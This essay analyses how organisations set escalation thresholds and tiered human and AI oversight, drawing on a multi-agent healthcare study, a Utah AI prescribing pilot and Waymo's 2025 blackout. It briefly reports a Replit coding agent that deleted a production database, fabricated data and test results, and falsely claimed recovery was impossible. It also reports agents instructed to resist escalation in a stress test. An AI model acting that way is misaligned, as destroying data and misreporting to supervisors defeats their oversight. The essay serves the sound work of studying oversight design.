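Organisations could also use AI systems as reviewers. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes TAO, a three-tier system designed to make AI safer in healthcare. All three tiers consist of AI agents, which are language models instructed to act as nurses, doctors or specialists. A human clinician joins only when the agents request one, so TAO is mostly a test of AI tiers rather than human ones.

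One agent decides what expertise a case needs, and another assigns the chosen expert agents to tiers, with up to three in tier 1, two in tier 2 and one in tier 3. Each expert gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. One expert's recommendation to escalate is enough to propose it, but the tier above can send the case back. Tier 2 accepted 85% of the cases that tier 1 referred, and tier 3 accepted 70% of those that tier 2 referred. A final agent then reads all the opinions and makes the decision.

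TAO did better than the alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. To find out which tiers mattered, Kim and colleagues removed agents one tier at a time and tested the system on unsafe or unethical medical requests. Safety fell most without tier 1 and least without tier 3. This fits how escalation works, since seniors cannot correct what the first line fails to refer. But tier 1 had three agents and tier 3 had only one, so the number of agents removed may explain much of the difference.

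The researchers also varied which tier got the strongest models. Putting them in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting them at the top was less safe. This comparison has a similar flaw. The lowest tier has room for more agents, so putting strong models there can mean using more of them. Still, the result suggests that AI tiers need not be arranged like a hospital's, where the most experienced people are at the top partly because they are scarce. A company can run many copies of its best model if it is willing to pay for them.

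In another test, the researchers instructed some agents to play down risks and resist escalating. TAO became less safe as the share of such agents grew, though it held up better than two rival multi-agent systems.

Shared blind spots are a particular concern when every tier runs on the same model, as in the test that removed tiers. Telling one copy to act as a nurse and another as a cardiologist does not give them different training. On a medical triage benchmark, a simple majority vote stopped improving at about 63% accuracy after three or four agents, as one would expect if the agents tended to make the same mistakes. TAO reached about 69% with six agents, but Kim and colleagues reported the best arrangement of tiers they found for each number of agents, which biases the comparison in TAO's favor.

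In another test of TAO, six doctors each made their own decisions on 20 triage scenarios, then reviewed the agents' reasoning and recommendations. TAO alone was right in 8 of the 20 cases. The doctors' feedback corrected four of its wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, which raised the total to 12. The doctors alone were right 51.8% of the time on average.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that people improve the system. If feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, all four changes would be corrections one time in 16. The doctors agreed moderately well about whether cases needed human oversight, but hardly at all about whether TAO's recommendations were appropriate. The study also did not compare TAO with a human senior tier, so it cannot show that AI agents could replace one.

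### Leaving it to the other person

Adding a second person can make the first less careful. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Gaube and colleagues found this risk in their hiring example.

In that example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100% for fit. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and the errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager judges whether each applicant's score is usable. A technician looks for problems across groups of applicants, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are unfair.

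A manager who sees one garbled transcript might assume that the technician will notice if it is part of a pattern. The technician, seeing a small dip in one group's scores, might assume that managers are correcting individual cases. The template also lets the technician and the compliance officers send a warning instead of stopping the AI system, so they could all warn each other while it kept scoring applicants.

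Diffusion of responsibility has to be severe before it cancels out the benefit of double review. Suppose a reviewer who would catch 80% of faults alone catches only 60% when a colleague is also checking. Two such reviewers, if independent, miss 16% of faults between them, compared with 20% for one reviewer working alone. The pair does worse than the single reviewer only if each catches less than about 55%, though shared blind spots would raise that figure. Escalation lacks this protection because seniors review only the cases that operators refer. If operators refer only 60% of faulty cases because they expect seniors to be watching, seniors who correct 90% of the faults they see will correct 54% of all faults.

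The best reply to this objection is to give each person a duty that nobody else can perform. The hiring manager could be required to score an interview personally whenever the transcript's error rate passes a set figure. The technician could be required to stop the system, not just report it, when one group's scores fall below a set limit. Gaube and colleagues also call for clearer roles and accountability but did not test whether these would solve the problem.

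Named duties are not enough if people lack the means to carry them out. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies. In one, nurses deliberately skipped checks when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy, which looks like diffusion of responsibility. But the studies also reported barriers such as interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse to do the check.

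### Deference and blind review

Even a reviewer who examines every case may defer to a more senior colleague. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a drug that a senior nurse has prepared.

There is some evidence of deference in breast screening. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland, where the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Pairs agreed more when the first reader had more experience than the second, and less when the second had more. This suggests that junior second readers were following their seniors, because if experience only made readers more accurate, agreement should have risen with the experience of either reader.

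This did not measurably affect the number of cancers found. But de Vries and colleagues had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, so they could not count the ones that both readers had missed. They also could not tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

The obvious remedy is to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied this in 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres, where other readers settled any disagreement. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not want to recall her, the second wanted to about 2.3% of the time either way.

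Seeing the first opinion therefore made second readers more likely to repeat an alarm, but no less likely to raise one that the first reader had not. A second tier is meant to catch what the first misses, and blinding second readers to the first opinion made no visible difference to this. It also had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Among recalled women, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when not, so blinding may have prevented some needless recalls. Differences between centres could also explain the difference, since the first readers recalled fewer women at the blinded centres too.

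Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study more favourable to blinding, in which screening caught 83% of cancers with blinded double reading and 76% with unblinded double reading. That programme had no third reader to settle disagreements. Blinding takes little effort where software can hide the first answer, so it seems worth using despite the mixed evidence.

Blind review is harder to use in escalation, because seniors know from the referral itself that the operator was worried. An organisation could mix referred cases with randomly chosen unreferred ones, hide which cases were referred, and ask seniors to record a decision before they see the operator's. This would suit audits better than emergencies, when seniors need to hear at once what the operator knows. De Vries and colleagues suggest another exception for newly qualified readers, who could learn from seeing a first reader's opinion.

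### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment.

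Htin argues that the driver's distraction was a predictable result of asking someone to watch a mostly reliable machine. This is only partly convincing, because streaming a show is more of a choice than letting one's mind wander. But the company designed both the car and the job, so the driver's fault does not excuse it.

Htin also describes how social workers who use predictive software in child welfare can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Tiers can create another problem for operators. An operator who refers many harmless cases may look incompetent, but one who fails to refer a dangerous case makes it easy for senior staff to defend themselves by saying that nobody told them.

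Protecting people who escalate would weaken both traps. An organisation could tolerate needless referrals made in good faith, just as it should tolerate needless stops. It could also log each referral and, if it was rejected, who rejected it and why, so that responsibility passes to senior staff along with the case. The log would also show when an operator had failed to refer an obvious danger, so operators would still be accountable for real negligence.

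There is little direct evidence that such protection works. Zhao and colleagues recommend "safe communication" during checks, but the four studies they reviewed that tested ways to improve double checking used measures such as reminders, training and barcode audits.

The Dutch screening programme shows that junior staff can catch what their seniors miss if someone is required to review their disagreements. The mammographers who took the X-rays were not official readers, but they recorded whether they would recall each woman. If a mammographer would have recalled a woman whom both radiologists had cleared, a supervising radiologist had to review the case. The programme recalled 22 women after these reviews, and six of them had cancer.

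## Where to set the escalation threshold

Senior staff can correct only the cases that reach them, but every case they examine takes up their time and makes someone wait. An organisation therefore needs an escalation threshold, which is the level of risk, doubt or severity above which a case goes to a higher tier.

### The basic rule

Suppose an AI system has made a decision, and someone has to choose whether to let it stand or send it to a senior. Let

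- *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong;
- *L* be the harm if a wrong decision stands;
- *r* be the share of wrong decisions that seniors correct;
- *c* be the cost of escalating, including the harm done by delay.

(The letters *r* and *c* had other meanings in the previous section.)

If the decision stands, the expected harm is *p* × *L*. If it goes to a senior, the expected harm falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but the organisation also pays *c*. Escalating is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

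*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The threshold is therefore

*p*\* = *c* / (*r* × *L*).

If escalating costs $20, a wrong decision does $10,000 of harm and seniors correct 80% of wrong decisions, *p*\* is 20 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 0.25%. An operator should then escalate even a decision that is 99.7% likely to be right. The threshold is so low because the harm is 500 times the cost of a review.

The threshold should be lower when an error would do more harm. At the same cost of escalating, it is 5% for an error that does $500 of harm and 0.0025% for one that does $1 million. An error that does less than $25 of harm is never worth escalating. A single threshold for every case would waste senior staff's time on trivial decisions and let dangerous ones through without review.

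The harm also depends on which answer the operator is about to give. In the Austin school bus case, only a mistaken "go" could have hurt a child, so Waymo could reasonably set a very low escalation threshold for telling the car to go and require no escalation for telling it to stay.

The formula assumes that seniors never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn a share *s* of correct decisions, and each mistake does harm *M*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *s* × *M*) / (*r* × *L* + *s* × *M*). With *s* at 0.5% and *M* at $10,000, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 0.87%, so even this low error rate means seniors should see fewer cases.

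The formula also assumes that *c* stays the same however many cases are escalated, which is no longer true once a queue forms. It treats one loss of $1 million as no worse than 100 losses of $10,000, though a hospital might consider the single large loss worse. Finally, it includes only the benefit to the escalated case. Escalation may also reveal a fault that affects other cases, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat lower.

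Estimating *p* is the hardest part. Nobody can tell by feel whether a decision has a 0.2% or a 0.3% chance of being wrong, so organisations rely on triggers that flag the riskier cases.

### When faults are rare

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases a day and gets 10 wrong. The organisation can choose between a sensitive trigger, which escalates 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones, and a selective trigger, which escalates 70% of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the correct ones.

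| | Sensitive trigger | Selective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases escalated | 9 | 7 |
| Sound cases escalated (false alarms) | About 500 | About 50 |
| Total escalated | About 509 | About 57 |
| Share of escalated cases that are faulty | 1.8% | 12% |

Even the selective trigger escalates mostly sound cases, because sound cases outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. At that ratio, a false-alarm rate of only 5% means that more than 98% of a trigger's alarms are false.

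The sensitive trigger is still the better choice at the costs used above. It escalates about 452 more cases a day and catches two more faults, so about 0.44% of the extra cases are faulty, above the 0.25% threshold. The extra reviews cost about $9,000 a day and prevent about $16,000 of harm.

This result depends heavily on the numbers. The selective trigger is better if a wrong decision does less than about $5,600 of harm, or if fewer than about six cases in 10,000 are faulty. To choose between the triggers, managers need to know the cost of a review, the harm from a missed fault, how often seniors correct faults, how each trigger performs on real cases and how common faults are. The fault rate includes faults that nobody noticed, so managers again need a random sample of unescalated cases.

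Managers should also find out which faults each trigger misses. The sensitive trigger is worth the added reviews if one of the two extra faults it catches could kill someone, but not if both are trivial. The calculation also assumes that senior staff stay equally careful with either trigger, but people who see 500 false alarms a day may become less careful.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

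Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI, with machines that read printed characters. In 1957 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. The machine estimates the probability of each possible character. Under Chow's rule, it rejects the character if the highest of these probabilities is below 1 − *t*, where *t* is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If having a person read a digit costs 2 cents and misreading one costs 50 cents, *t* is 4%, and the machine should reject any digit for which the highest probability is below 96%.

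Chow's rule is the formula above with *r* set to 1. It gives every rejection the same penalty, as if the person who takes over were equally reliable on every character. In practice, some cases that are hard for a machine are just as hard for a person.

In "learning to defer", a system is trained to predict whether it or the human is more likely to be right about each case. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 2018 and 2020 that take this approach. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about a blurred scan and the radiologist has a 60% chance. On a clearer scan of an unusual condition, the software has a 90% chance and the radiologist 99%. A rule that escalates whenever the software is less than 80% sure would send the radiologist only the blurred scan, while learning to defer would send only the unusual one.

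Escalation is worthwhile when (*h* − *m*) × *L* > *c*, where *h* is the chance that the human is right and *m* is the chance that the machine is right. This version accounts for errors that senior staff introduce, because those errors lower *h*. With the earlier costs, the human needs to be only 0.2 percentage points more likely than the machine to be right.

To learn *h*, the system needs records of many human decisions for which the right answers were later established. The records must include easy-looking cases that would not normally go to senior staff. The estimates go out of date when experienced staff leave or workloads rise. A hospital with a few hundred escalated cases a year probably has too little data for this, and would do better with a simple threshold and regular checks on whether its senior staff improve the decisions escalated to them.

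### When to take back control from an agent

Chow's rule treats each case separately, but an AI agent's errors can compound over a long task. If a coding agent misreads a failing test, it may edit the wrong file, and the result may mislead it further. Yan and colleagues modelled a supervisor who oversees one such task and can either let the agent work alone or take over and direct the work with the AI's help. A supervisor who takes over also chooses how much effort to spend on checking.

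They describe the risk with a Hawkes process, in which every error raises the rate of further errors for a while. In its simplest form,

error rate now = *μ* + the sum of *φ*(time since each past error),

where *μ* is the ordinary rate and *φ* is an extra risk that fades with time. The full model has two kinds of error, false beliefs about the project and faulty actions, and either kind can make the other more likely.

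An invented example shows how this affects when to hand control back. Suppose an agent ordinarily makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every hour. A supervisor willing to let the agent work alone at any rate up to 0.3 should keep control for one hour after a single error, and for two hours after two errors in quick succession, provided no more occur.

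Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict later ones, using 163 sessions of coding agents and 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals. In both sets, forecasts that used the history of errors did better than otherwise similar forecasts that did not. The evidence is preliminary because the coding sessions set aside for testing contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional. Errors might also cluster because some tasks are harder throughout, rather than because one error leads to another.

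The model of supervision needs further assumptions:

- The supervisor sees every error as it happens and knows which kind it is.
- Checking makes an error less likely to lead to others, but does not make any single error less serious.
- The agent's way of working stays fixed during the task.
- The supervisor sets how quickly a handover is likely to happen, not its exact moment, and every handover has a cost.

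Yan and colleagues then trained a program to make the supervisor's choices in a simulation. The program's score combined project quality with penalties for operation, checking, handovers and instability. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Score when the agent starts in charge | Score when the human starts in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over as needed, using the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
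| Hand over as needed, without using the timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never hand over | −98.1 | −96.0 |

The policy that used the timing of errors did best from both starting points. When the human started in charge, the policy that ignored timing did worse than never handing over control. Of the eight learned policies Yan and colleagues tried, only one beat leaving the human in charge throughout.

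The right amount of human control also varied greatly with the assumptions. When the agent started in charge, the human was in control 46.4% of the time in the main simulation, 0.9% if errors were half as contagious and 73.6% if they were 1.5 times as contagious. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its main value cut the human's time in control from 76.0% to 13.7%.

A company cannot copy these figures, because the simulation relies on assumptions about how errors spread and how well checking works. Its qualitative result is more useful: if errors cluster, operators should escalate more readily after an error and wait for a quiet period before letting the agent work alone again.

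The assumption that supervisors see errors at once is especially doubtful. Yan and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. The agent had earlier fabricated data and test results. A supervisor who relied on its reports would have wrongly believed the period was quiet. Yan and colleagues leave delays in detection to future work. They also note that a critical incident may need an immediate override, which their model does not cover.

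### Why stated confidence is not enough

An AI system's own confidence is a reliable source for *p* only if the system is calibrated, meaning that it is right 99% of the time when it states 99% confidence. The chance of an error at that confidence is then 1%.

At low thresholds, a small miscalibration can reverse the decision on whether to escalate. Suppose a system states 99.9% confidence but is right only 99% of the time. Its stated chance of error is 0.1%, below the 0.25% threshold, so nobody escalates the case, even though the real chance is 1%, four times the threshold. To be 95% sure that answers at a given confidence level are wrong less than 0.25% of the time, an organisation would have to check about 1,200 of them and find no errors. It would have to check again after a software update or a change in the kind of cases the system receives.

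A flaw that produces a wrong answer can also produce high confidence in it. If haemorrhage-detection software has learned to treat a certain calcification as blood, it may be most confident about the scans it gets wrong.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. Suppose a review costs $20 and prevents 80% of the expected harm. A decision with a 0.01% chance of doing $1 million of harm is worth escalating, since the review prevents $80 of expected harm. A decision with a 10% chance of doing $100 of harm is not, since the review prevents only $8. The tiered AI system that Kim and colleagues built for healthcare often requested human review when its agents were highly confident, mostly in cases the agents rated as high or critical risk.

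Confidence is still useful for ranking similar cases. If a hospital's senior staff have time to check 50 of today's scans, it makes sense to start with the least certain ones and include a few chosen at random from the rest.

### Fixed rules, risk scores and operators' judgement

Organisations can apply a threshold through a fixed rule, a score that combines several signs of risk, or the judgement of the people involved. A pilot programme in Utah uses all three. Since January 2026, Doctronic, a health technology company, has used AI there to process prescription renewals. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out when a case must go to a physician.

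| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example from Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Works from the first day and is easy to audit | Misses dangers its designers did not foresee | A newer prescription with a different dose or schedule goes to a physician |
| Risk score | Weighs many signs together, and managers can adjust it | Needs many past cases with known outcomes, and can become inaccurate unnoticed | The AI refers cases whose clinical complexity exceeds a preset limit |
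| Human judgement | Can use information that the system never recorded | Varies with skill, fatigue and fear of blame | A pharmacist can refer any AI renewal, and a patient can request a physician at any point |

Fixed rules suit decisions with very high stakes. If an organisation can never show that its system's error rate is below 0.01%, then, given the costs above, it should escalate every decision that could do more than $250,000 of harm, and a risk score would add nothing. Risk scores work better for the many ordinary cases, where a fixed rule would escalate too many or too few.

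Human judgement works best as an addition to both. A pharmacist may know that a patient has just come out of hospital, which the AI might not know. But people should not be able to cancel an escalation required by a fixed rule just because the case looks fine to them, since these rules are meant to catch problems that are easy to miss.

Adding triggers also adds false alarms. Three independent triggers that each escalate 2% of sound cases together escalate almost 6% of them. An organisation should therefore test the triggers together as well as separately.

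### Relaxing the threshold in Utah

A new AI system has no track record, so nobody can estimate *p* with much confidence. One solution is to have people review everything at first and then review less as evidence accumulates. Utah's contract with Doctronic does this in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every AI renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
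| Two | The next 1,000 | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, so reaching the set number of patients is not supposed to be enough. The contract lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores, which leaves officials wide discretion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, it departs from the contract.

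About seven months after it began, the pilot was still in Phase One. The state's results from the first five months come to the following for every 1,000 requests:

- The AI recommended renewal in 720 cases. The reviewing physician agreed in about 655 and wanted more information in about 65.
- A second physician examined those 65. In about 22, neither physician found the renewal appropriate on the information the AI had gathered.
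- The AI escalated the other 280 cases. Physicians considered about 87 of these escalations overly cautious.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But Utah's AI office wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

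The formula supports the state's caution. At $20 each, the 87 needless escalations cost $1,740 for every 1,000 requests. If loosening the system removed all of them but let through one more error that did $10,000 of harm, the change would cost more than it saved. A needless escalation may cost well over $20, though, if a patient runs out of medicine while waiting. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas.

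The pilot's results should also be read with some caution because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the state relaxes the rules. Utah has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That agreement is reassuring about ordinary competence, but physicians and an AI trained on standard medical practice could easily overlook the same problem.

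In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason in Phase One, but not in Phase Two, when patients can collect their medicine before a physician has reviewed the case. A physician who finds an error the next day can still phone the patient, so later review prevents some harm, but less than review beforehand.

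### How much evidence is enough

If reviewers check *n* decisions and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. A cautious organisation would stop reviewing every case only when this figure falls below the threshold, which means when

*n* > 3 × *r* × *L* / *c*.

With the earlier costs, this takes 1,200 reviewed cases without an error, or about 1,900 with one error. Utah's first two phases cover 1,250 patients, which would be just enough for errors that do $10,000 of harm, if none occur. For errors that do $1 million of harm, it would take 120,000 cases. Phase One alone covers 250 patients, and finding no serious errors among them would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2%.

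Under the contract, every patient counts equally, whatever the drug. Its list of 192 medicines includes vitamin D, which seldom does much harm if renewed by mistake, and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. A thousand safe renewals of vitamin D provide almost no evidence that apixaban renewals are safe. Utah could count patients separately for each group of drugs, and keep reviewing every blood thinner renewal long after it stops reviewing every vitamin renewal.

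The American College of Physicians makes a related objection in a joint letter to the chair of the licensing board. It argues that high agreement with physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use independently across real patient populations. It adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Such patients are probably a small minority, so a system could miss many of them and still agree with physicians more than 90% of the time.

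An overall record can be misleading. Suppose 99% of requests are routine, with an error rate of 0.01%, and 1% are unusual, with an error rate of 5%. The overall error rate is about 0.06%, well below the 0.25% threshold, and 1,250 reviewed cases would have a 47% chance of including no errors at all. Yet the error rate for unusual cases is 20 times the threshold, and those cases may also have higher stakes.

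Random sampling in Phase Three would reveal the problem slowly. If an error occurs once in 10,000 renewals and physicians review 5% of them, they will see it about once in every 200,000 renewals. Reviewers could find it sooner by checking more of the unusual cases, such as patients with several conditions or a recent change of dose. They could also test the AI on invented patients with rare and dangerous combinations of symptoms and drugs, though these tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

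People who try to deceive the system are another kind of rare case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents but says outside testers found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely, which is plausible, but a safety record based on honest patients cannot show how the system would respond to deception.

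An organisation need not review everything forever, but a good record on common cases should not lower the scrutiny of rare ones. Physicians also make mistakes in unusual cases, and they may stop reading closely when they approve one routine renewal after another. Reviewing fewer vitamin renewals would give them more time for blood thinners.

Evidence also loses value when the system changes. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep" in a commentary on the pilot, according to TechTarget. Once an AI tool is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. In its proposal, Doctronic expects to update the AI regularly and use clinical outcomes to train it, but the review phases are based on the number of patients since the start of the pilot, not since the latest update. It would be safer to return the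 affected types of case to full review after any substantial change.

The same applies when AI takes on a new task. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which AI from another company, Nolla Health, writes first-time prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. Unlike a renewal, a first prescription does not start from a physician's earlier diagnosis and choice of drug. Review of Nolla's system should therefore be relaxed only if its own cases justify it, however well Doctronic's system has performed.

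## What happens when too many cases are escalated

Each additional escalation is a much greater burden when senior staff already have a queue than when they are free, although the threshold formula in the previous section treated this burden as fixed. Each extra case makes others wait longer, and if most cases turn out to be harmless, senior staff may pay less attention to all of them.

### How waiting times grow

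Suppose one senior can handle *μ* cases an hour, and cases arrive at random at an average of *λ* an hour. The average time a case waits before the senior starts on it is

*λ* / [*μ* × (*μ* − *λ*)] hours.

This is the standard formula for a queue with one server, here the senior. It assumes that the senior takes cases in order of arrival and that some take much longer than others. For a senior who handles 12 cases an hour, or one every 5 minutes on average, it gives these waits:

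| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the senior's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 12 or more | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

Raising arrivals from 6 to 11 cases an hour less than doubles the senior's work but makes the average wait 11 times as long. Cases arrive at random and sometimes cluster, and the senior can clear the resulting backlog only in spare time, which falls from 30 minutes an hour to 5.

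An extra escalated case mostly delays other cases. When 6 cases an hour are escalated, one more adds about 15 minutes of waiting, 5 for itself and 10 for the cases behind it. At 11 an hour, it adds nearly 12 hours, and only 55 minutes of that is its own wait. If a minute of waiting costs $1 and the review itself costs $20, the full cost of escalating rises from $35 to $735. The escalation threshold for the $10,000 error used earlier then rises from about 0.4% to about 9%. For a $1 million error it is still only 0.09%, so a long queue is a reason to stop escalating minor cases but not to stop escalating dangerous ones.

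Operators don't normally see the delay their escalations cause, but a company could show them the length of the queue. AI agents could use the same information. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes human attention as the scarce resource in supervising many agents, and suggests that an agent may have to weigh the disruption of interrupting someone against the risk of going ahead. The company would still need fixed rules for irreversible steps, such as deleting a database, because an agent might otherwise take one without approval when the queue is long.

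### Requests with a common cause

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so the timing of one doesn't help predict when the next will come. This is reasonable when cars meet unrelated obstacles in different cities, but wrong when a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update causes many requests at once.

Suppose 60 cases reach the senior during a ten-hour shift. That is 6 an hour, so the formula predicts an average wait of 5 minutes. But if all 60 arrive together, the average wait is almost two and a half hours, and the last case waits nearly five hours.

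Large teams can make this danger harder to see. Ten seniors who share 60 independent cases an hour are as busy as one senior with 6, but a case waits about two seconds on average because a senior is nearly always free. The company may conclude that it has more staff than it needs. Yet if 600 cases arrive together, the ten seniors will take five hours to clear them, as long as one senior takes to clear 60.

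### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) described the incident in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides. Smart Cities Dive gives PG&E's times for the outage, and Mass Transit (2026) reports the mayor's text messages.

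| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars meet the first dark signals |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's main outage begins |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks; Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck |
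| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the removal of its cars |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They coped well for the first few hours, but then agents fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. The sun set just before 5 p.m., and the darkness may have made the cars less certain about the signals, though Waymo's filing does not mention this.

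Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counts stops, about two per car, as separate cars when it refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Some of the stops were caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers moved two more.

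Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or how long each took. If all 7,000 crossings had happened between noon and 6 p.m. and each had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have occupied about ten of the roughly 70 agents on duty for the whole fleet. At three minutes each, it would have occupied 58. Unless the answers were slow, the average load alone probably does not explain the delays. The requests may have bunched together, or only some agents may have been certified to answer them.

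Another possible cause is a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, as Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo had explained the backlog. He has seen such systems elsewhere in the industry and thinks they can make delays keep growing. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent answering requests in order of arrival could have ended up advising a car that had no room to move.

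### Emergency services on hold

At a public hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, also counted three events that affected the fire department, but warned that city records could not give a complete picture.

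Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on the hotline. During a surge, a company should have staff who only answer its emergency line, because a firefighter can report things that may be missing from the cars' own requests, such as that a stationary car is in front of a fire truck.

Mayor Lurie reached Waymo's executives almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo suspended rides nine minutes after his text about the fire truck. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes him as saying that he asked the chief executive to take the cars off the road, and "They complied." Waymo told the hearing that it also suspended rides because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic. Emergency dispatchers should be able to reach the company without a mayor's help. Since 1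 July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds.

### What went wrong

Waymo's explanation is mostly about the escalation threshold. The company introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. For a single car at a dark intersection, a second opinion is worth a few seconds' wait. The waits grew longer when hundreds of cars could request confirmation at once, and Waymo had not adjusted the threshold to the size of its fleet.

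Some critics blamed staffing. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that the agents' location had made no difference. His claim is plausible, since Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but the company would not tell the supervisors how many staff it had added for surges.

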